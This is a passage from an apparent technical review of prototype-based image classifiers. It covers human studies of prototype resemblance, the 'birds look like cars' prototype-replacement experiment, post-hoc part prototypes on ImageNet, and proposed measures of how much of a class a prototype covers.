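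Their explanation is that the network uses similarity only to tell classes apart. An image of a wolf only needs to be closer to the wolf prototype than to the other six, which a patch can achieve without looking much like the wolf in the photograph. They add that using few prototypes makes a model easier to understand but may make the matches worse, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy and resemblance need different numbers of stored images.

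They mention this only in passing and give no figure for the resemblance. TesNet's prototypes also represent patches, so the case doesn't directly test whole photographs of wolves. It does show that a network with one prototype per class can classify varied photographs well while its explanations fail.

### What people saw in the matches

The main study covers six part-prototype networks and ACE, a method that cuts photographs into segments and groups the segments by their features. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet that tries to make prototypes distinct and narrow. Davoodi and colleagues trained each method on CUB-200-2011, Stanford Cars and the seven ImageNet classes, and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk for three tasks:

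1. Workers saw two prototypes and chose the one that marked a relevant part of the animal or car.
2. Workers saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region that a network had matched to it, and chose the pair with the more similar regions.
3. Workers saw a photograph with its ten most similar prototypes and guessed which label the network had chosen.

The researchers also ran versions of the first two tasks in which workers could answer "both" or "none". The table gives the results of these versions and of the guessing task.

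| Method | Prototype marks a relevant part | Prototype resembles the matched region | Workers guess the network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People found most of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes meaningful, but no method produced a convincing match even half the time. The researchers had picked the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, so weak or irrelevant prototypes don't explain the low scores.

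The wording of the task might partly explain the low resemblance scores. Workers had to choose the closer of two pairs, so an acceptable pair could lose to a better one. However, the first task had similar wording, and TesNet still scored 95%. The resemblance scores average about 36%, so the two pairs in a question together received about 72%. If each method appeared equally often, workers must have answered "none" in at least 28% of the questions.

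More seriously, the study has no upper benchmark. If workers had also judged two beaks of the same species, photographed from the same side, it would be clearer whether 43% is poor or close to the highest rate people would give. The results also combine all three datasets, so they don't show whether matches were worse for ImageNet than for cropped birds. And the paper reports the number of comparisons (1,984 for the resemblance scores above) but not the number of people who made them.

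The high scores for guessing labels are compatible with the low scores for resemblance, because workers saw a class number and a confidence value next to each prototype. They could add up the confidence for each number and give the right answer without looking at the pictures. This was harder with ProtoPool, whose prototypes each came with three class numbers. The researchers also used only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. On the bird dataset, ten were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions. The guessing task therefore shows that people can add up the confidence values, but not that they can see why those values are high.

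In an earlier study of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on one dataset, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), people rated how similar prototypes were to the matched regions and tried to work out a network's decision. Davoodi and colleagues report that *HIVE* also found poor resemblance, although people could follow ProtoTree's decision tree. They used choices between pairs instead of *HIVE*'s rating scales because two people may mean different things by the same score. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from *HIVE* in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that people may find quite different.

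Both studies concern parts, and a part such as a beak varies less than a whole photograph. People would therefore probably see even less resemblance between a random dog photograph and a single prototype for all dogs. But they might judge resemblance more leniently for whole animals, because they recognise both as dogs.

### Classifying birds by pictures of cars

If accuracy depended on prototypes that represent the classes, replacing them with pictures of something else should greatly reduce it. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this with ProtoViT. They trained the network on the 200 bird species, then replaced each of its 2,000 prototypes with the most similar feature vectors of image patches from Stanford Cars. They then retrained the last layer, which weighs the similarities. As a control, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB-200-2011.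 The table gives the accuracy on birds for three sizes and types of vision transformer, averaged over five runs.

| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

For CaiT-XXS-24, using car photographs led to a drop of only 1.5 percentage points. They did about as well as photographs of unfamiliar birds, so most of the drop seems to come from leaving the original training set and very little from using cars. The comparison slightly favours the cars, because Stanford Cars has several times as many photographs to search as the set of unfamiliar birds, which has 2,044.

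The method of replacement affects accuracy. When Baniecki and Biecek used car photographs in the projection step during training, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points. The better results depended on replacing each bird prototype with the closest car patch, which kept the new vectors near the old ones.

A little algebra helps to explain why the retrained last layer can recover so much. Suppose a network compares one feature vector $z$ with many prototypes by multiplying them, and let the rows of a matrix $P$ be the prototypes. The similarities are $s=Pz$. If the prototypes point in enough different directions to span feature space, there is a matrix $P^+$ with $P^+P=I$, so any linear classifier $Wz$ can be written as

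$$Wz=(WP^+)\,s .$$

The similarities then contain all the information in $z$, whether the prototypes come from birds, cars or random numbers. ProtoViT compares several patches and keeps the best match, so the formula describes only part of its computation. But the formula shows that 2,000 prototypes can work as coordinates even if none of them represents a species.

Some of the resulting explanations look absurd, but others look oddly reasonable. The network matched the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched blue parts of a lazuli bunting to blue parts of cars. A person can see these likenesses, but a car part that resembles part of a bird doesn't represent the bird's species.

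Baniecki and Biecek's experiment shows that a network's accuracy is not evidence that its prototypes are good. It isn't evidence that ordinary prototypes are bad, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They deliberately altered trained networks, whereas an ordinary ProtoViT displays patches from photographs of the right species, which may resemble the matched regions much better. Only the researchers judged resemblance, and they warn that their own reading of the matches is biased. The experiment also used ten prototypes per species, so it doesn't show what would happen with one.

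### What each dataset keeps the same

A good match between photographs and prototypes also means more on some datasets than on others, because the datasets differ in which kinds of variation are removed before training.

| Dataset | Largely the same within a class | Still varies within a class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Position, size, background and contrast | Shape and slant of the strokes |
| CUB-200-2011, cropped | Position and size of the bird, body plan | Sex, age, pose, viewpoint and background near the bird |
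| Stanford Cars | Shape of the car | Colour, viewpoint and background |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images with one main object | Breed or model, colour, pose, viewpoint and background |
| ImageNet | Kind of object | Nearly everything else, though less breed in narrow classes |

MNIST is the only one of these datasets in which two whole images can usually be compared by laying one over the other, so success on it is strong evidence about digits but very little evidence about photographs.

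Cropping moves the bird photographs slightly closer to this ideal. When Chen and colleagues left them uncropped, ProtoPNet lost between 4 and 6 points of accuracy. Cropping makes the bird's position and size in the picture more consistent, but members of a species can still look different. A male red-winged blackbird is black with red shoulders, while the female is streaky brown. Young gulls are mottled brown and become white and grey as they grow up. A bird shows the underside of its wings in flight and folds them when it perches. One photograph can't show both sexes, every age and both wing positions, so even a narrow class of cropped photographs may not have a class prototype.

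Cars of one model are more alike because they share a design, but their front and side views have very little in common and their paint can be any colour. Researchers also prepare the Stanford Cars photographs differently. Davoodi and colleagues left them uncropped because they believed the dataset had no coordinates for cropping, whereas Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, used such coordinates to crop them. Reported accuracies on Stanford Cars are therefore not always for the same task.

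The bird and car datasets are also weak tests of prototypes because they contain few photographs per class. Researchers normally use about half for training, or around 30 photographs per bird species and 41 per car model. With ten prototypes per class, ProtoPNet has one prototype for every three or four training photographs. A prototype that accounts for only three photographs is closer to an instance than to a summary. By comparison, the digit network of Li and colleagues had 15 prototypes for more than 50,000 training images, or over 3,000 images each. On ImageNet, ten prototypes per class would have to account for over 100 photographs each.

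CIFAR-10 is a harder test of whether prototypes can summarize a class, because it has 5,000 training images per class and its classes are broad, such as dog. But its images are so small that details such as fur or feathers often disappear. Two images can look alike because both are blurry, so resemblance is harder to interpret.

Of the standard datasets, ImageNet is the closest to ordinary photographs, because its images vary in pose and background, as its annotations show. But researchers often use only small subsets of it, which makes classification much easier. With seven broad classes, each photograph has only six possible wrong labels, and a network can reach high accuracy using crude features, as it can with the snowmobiles in ImageNet-30.

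### Part prototypes on all of ImageNet

Most part-prototype networks have never run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, tried four of them with the published code and a ResNet-34, which is 75.1% accurate on its own. ProtoPNet reached 65.5% and Deformable ProtoPNet 63.4%. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, even when processing one image at a time.

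These figures probably understate what the networks could achieve, because the researchers mainly changed the numbers of classes and prototypes, and careful tuning or more memory would help. But accuracy dropped by about 10 points, while the networks of Wang and colleagues classified ImageNet with one centre per class about as well as an ordinary network. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't seem to require parts, or even a way of showing what a centre represents.

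Tan and colleagues propose a different approach, which takes a trained network apart without retraining it. For each class, the last layer has a weight vector $v$. Their method divides it into $k$ part prototypes:

1. Collect the feature vectors of all patches in the class's training photographs, and describe them as sums of $k$ patterns $p_1,\dots,p_k$ that contain no negative numbers. On birds, these patterns tend to mark parts such as the head, wings and belly.
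2. Multiply each pattern by a number $\alpha_i$ so that their sum comes as close as possible to $v$.
3. Divide whatever is missing into $k$ pieces $r_i$ and add one to each pattern, choosing pieces that respond to roughly the same places in the photographs.

The finished prototypes add up exactly to the original weights:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\alpha_i p_i+r_i\big).$$

The network therefore gives every photograph exactly the same scores as before. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with and without the missing pieces.

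| Prototypes per class | Patterns alone | With the missing pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 75.1% |

In this network, at least, the parts found in the photographs account for only a small share of the accuracy. With a vision transformer, three patterns alone reached 50.8% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the whole network. The rest of the accuracy comes from pieces the method adds to make the sum correct.

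The final 75.1% also follows from arithmetic, since splitting $v$ into any three random vectors that sum to it would give the same accuracy. A single prototype per class would too, because it would have to be $v$ itself. This is perhaps the clearest example of accuracy that carries no information about the prototypes, although it is an advantage for anyone who wants to explain a network without making it worse.

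Tan and colleagues also tested their bird prototypes separately. One of their tests used the labelled body parts in CUB-200-2011 to check whether a prototype matches the same part in different photographs. With a ResNet-34, 62% of their prototypes passed, compared with 15% for ProtoPNet. For ImageNet, the largest and most varied dataset, they report accuracy but do not measure whether the prototypes represent anything. They provide only pictures, such as heat maps of three prototypes in three photographs of sled dogs.

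### What researchers usually measure

Most of the field has the same imbalance. Elhadri and colleagues began with 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 from leading conferences and journals, 42 of them about images. Forty-five of the 53 present new methods, and only three are analyses. Researchers in the field mostly compare accuracy on tidy datasets with balanced classes. When they assess explanations, they tend to use automatic scores, such as whether a prototype stays in place after a small change to the image. Elhadri and colleagues find no agreement on how to judge explanations and very few evaluations by experts, which are slow and expensive. They also describe broader image tasks as little explored, and Baniecki and Biecek complain that the field has stagnated on datasets of birds and cars.

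In one of the more thorough comparisons, Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a network that shares prototypes among classes without storing them as separate vectors. They applied 22 automatic measures, 13 of them new, and added datasets to the usual ones. One was NICO, which contains about 13,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal. They used colours to divide it so that the training and test photographs had different backgrounds.

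| Network | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Cars | NICO with different backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% |

An accuracy of 90% on new backgrounds is encouraging, but measuring how much the new backgrounds lowered accuracy would require a second test with familiar ones. Choosing among ten kinds of animal is also much easier than choosing among 200 species, and all three networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes animals in many settings. The example explanations are less encouraging. In NICO, the region that matched a prototype was often much larger than the region shown for the prototype, and PIP-Net's prototypes often fell on the background.

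Consistency was low for all three networks on the bird images, which had labelled parts to check against. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype may show one clear thing in a single photograph but usually corresponds to several things across the test set. This is a problem for anyone who reads a prototype as a summary, because the best-matching training patch alone doesn't show what else the prototype responds to.

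They also counted the prototypes whose similarity to a photograph was at least a tenth of the highest similarity. For a bird photograph, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes met this threshold, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. An explanation that displays ten of the 1,350 leaves out almost all of them, although many of those left out may have weights close to zero.

One of their inferences, that background prototypes play a significant role in decisions, is weaker. Accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1% when they removed the prototypes that ProtoPNet's own check identifies as background. But results varied by more than a point between training runs, and accuracy on NICO rose very slightly after the same step. Their networks were also 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than the original papers report, partly because they used the same simplified settings for every network.

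The 22 measures cover many useful properties, including stability, overlap with the object and distance between prototypes. However, none uses human judgments of whether two images look alike, and none measures what share of a class a prototype represents.

### Tests that would bear on the question

Replacing the prototypes, as Baniecki and Biecek did, would be a useful routine control. If a classifier does nearly as well with prototypes from unrelated photographs, its accuracy shouldn't count in favour of the originals. Repeating the training would be another easy check. Elhadri and colleagues note that different training runs often produce different prototypes. If a class had one clearly best representative, separate runs should tend to find it or something that looks like it. If they didn't, that would suggest that many images serve equally well, either because the class is very uniform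 or because the network can classify images without a representative one.

To tell these two apart, researchers need to measure how much of a class a prototype resembles. Call this its coverage:

$$C(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(p,x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random photographs of the class, and $r(p,x_i)$ is 1 if a person says that photograph $x_i$ looks like the prototype and 0 otherwise. The photographs have to be random because a selection of the closest matches would hide everything that the prototype fails to cover.

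A prototype's coverage needs to be compared with that of a random photograph from the class, since any photograph will resemble some members of its class. Suppose a class consists of several kinds of photograph with shares $q_1,q_2,\dots$, and two photographs look alike only if they are of the same kind. The best prototype covers the largest share, $\max_s q_s$, while a random photograph covers $\sum_s q_s^2$ on average. For the earlier class of 100 cars, the results are as follows.

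| What must match for two photographs to look alike | Best single photograph | Random photograph, on average |
|---|---|---|
| View | 60% | 46% |
| View, colour and background | 6% | 4.6% |

In the second case, the best photograph is hardly better than a random one, and both fail. A class prototype should have high coverage, clearly above that of a random member of the class.

A prototype's average coverage can hide a subclass that it misses completely. Withholding subclass labels during training makes it possible to check each subclass separately. NICO suits this test because it divides each animal class into ten contexts, such as surroundings and activities, that the classifier doesn't have to learn. In the car example, a side view covers 60% of the class because it covers every side view but no front views or interiors. Its average coverage across the three views is only 33%. Kim and Ha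 applied the same idea to instances in their hidden-subclass test. For a class prototype, the lowest coverage of any subclass would be more informative than an average.

Changing only the background of a photograph would show how much a network's similarity score depends on the scene. CUB-200-2011 includes the outline of every bird, so researchers could cut birds out and place them in other scenes. With one prototype per class, the displayed image changes only if the predicted label does, so they would also have to record the photograph's similarity to the prototype. A sharp fall in similarity would mean that the network had partly matched the scene. ObjectNet's random rotations and viewpoints allow a similar check for household objects. These tests would not show whether two photographs look alike.

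Only people can judge that, but they may match the sleeping spaniel to the running greyhound simply because they know both are dogs. Davoodi and colleagues replaced class names with numbers to limit this problem in their guessing task, but people can still recognise a dog. Choosing the alternatives better might help. If the options are a greyhound on a beach and a cat asleep on a sofa, a person who judges by appearance may well choose the cat. Unfamiliar classes, such as similar species of bird, would also make people rely more on what they see.

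Measuring coverage would take a manageable number of judgments. Judging about 100 random photographs per class once each would estimate coverage to within roughly 10 percentage points. Testing one prototype for each of the seven ImageNet classes would take 700 judgments, fewer than the 1,984 comparisons behind the resemblance scores above. Testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 100,000, about a fifth of the number that Battleday and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. Comparing each prototype with a random member of its class would double these numbers.
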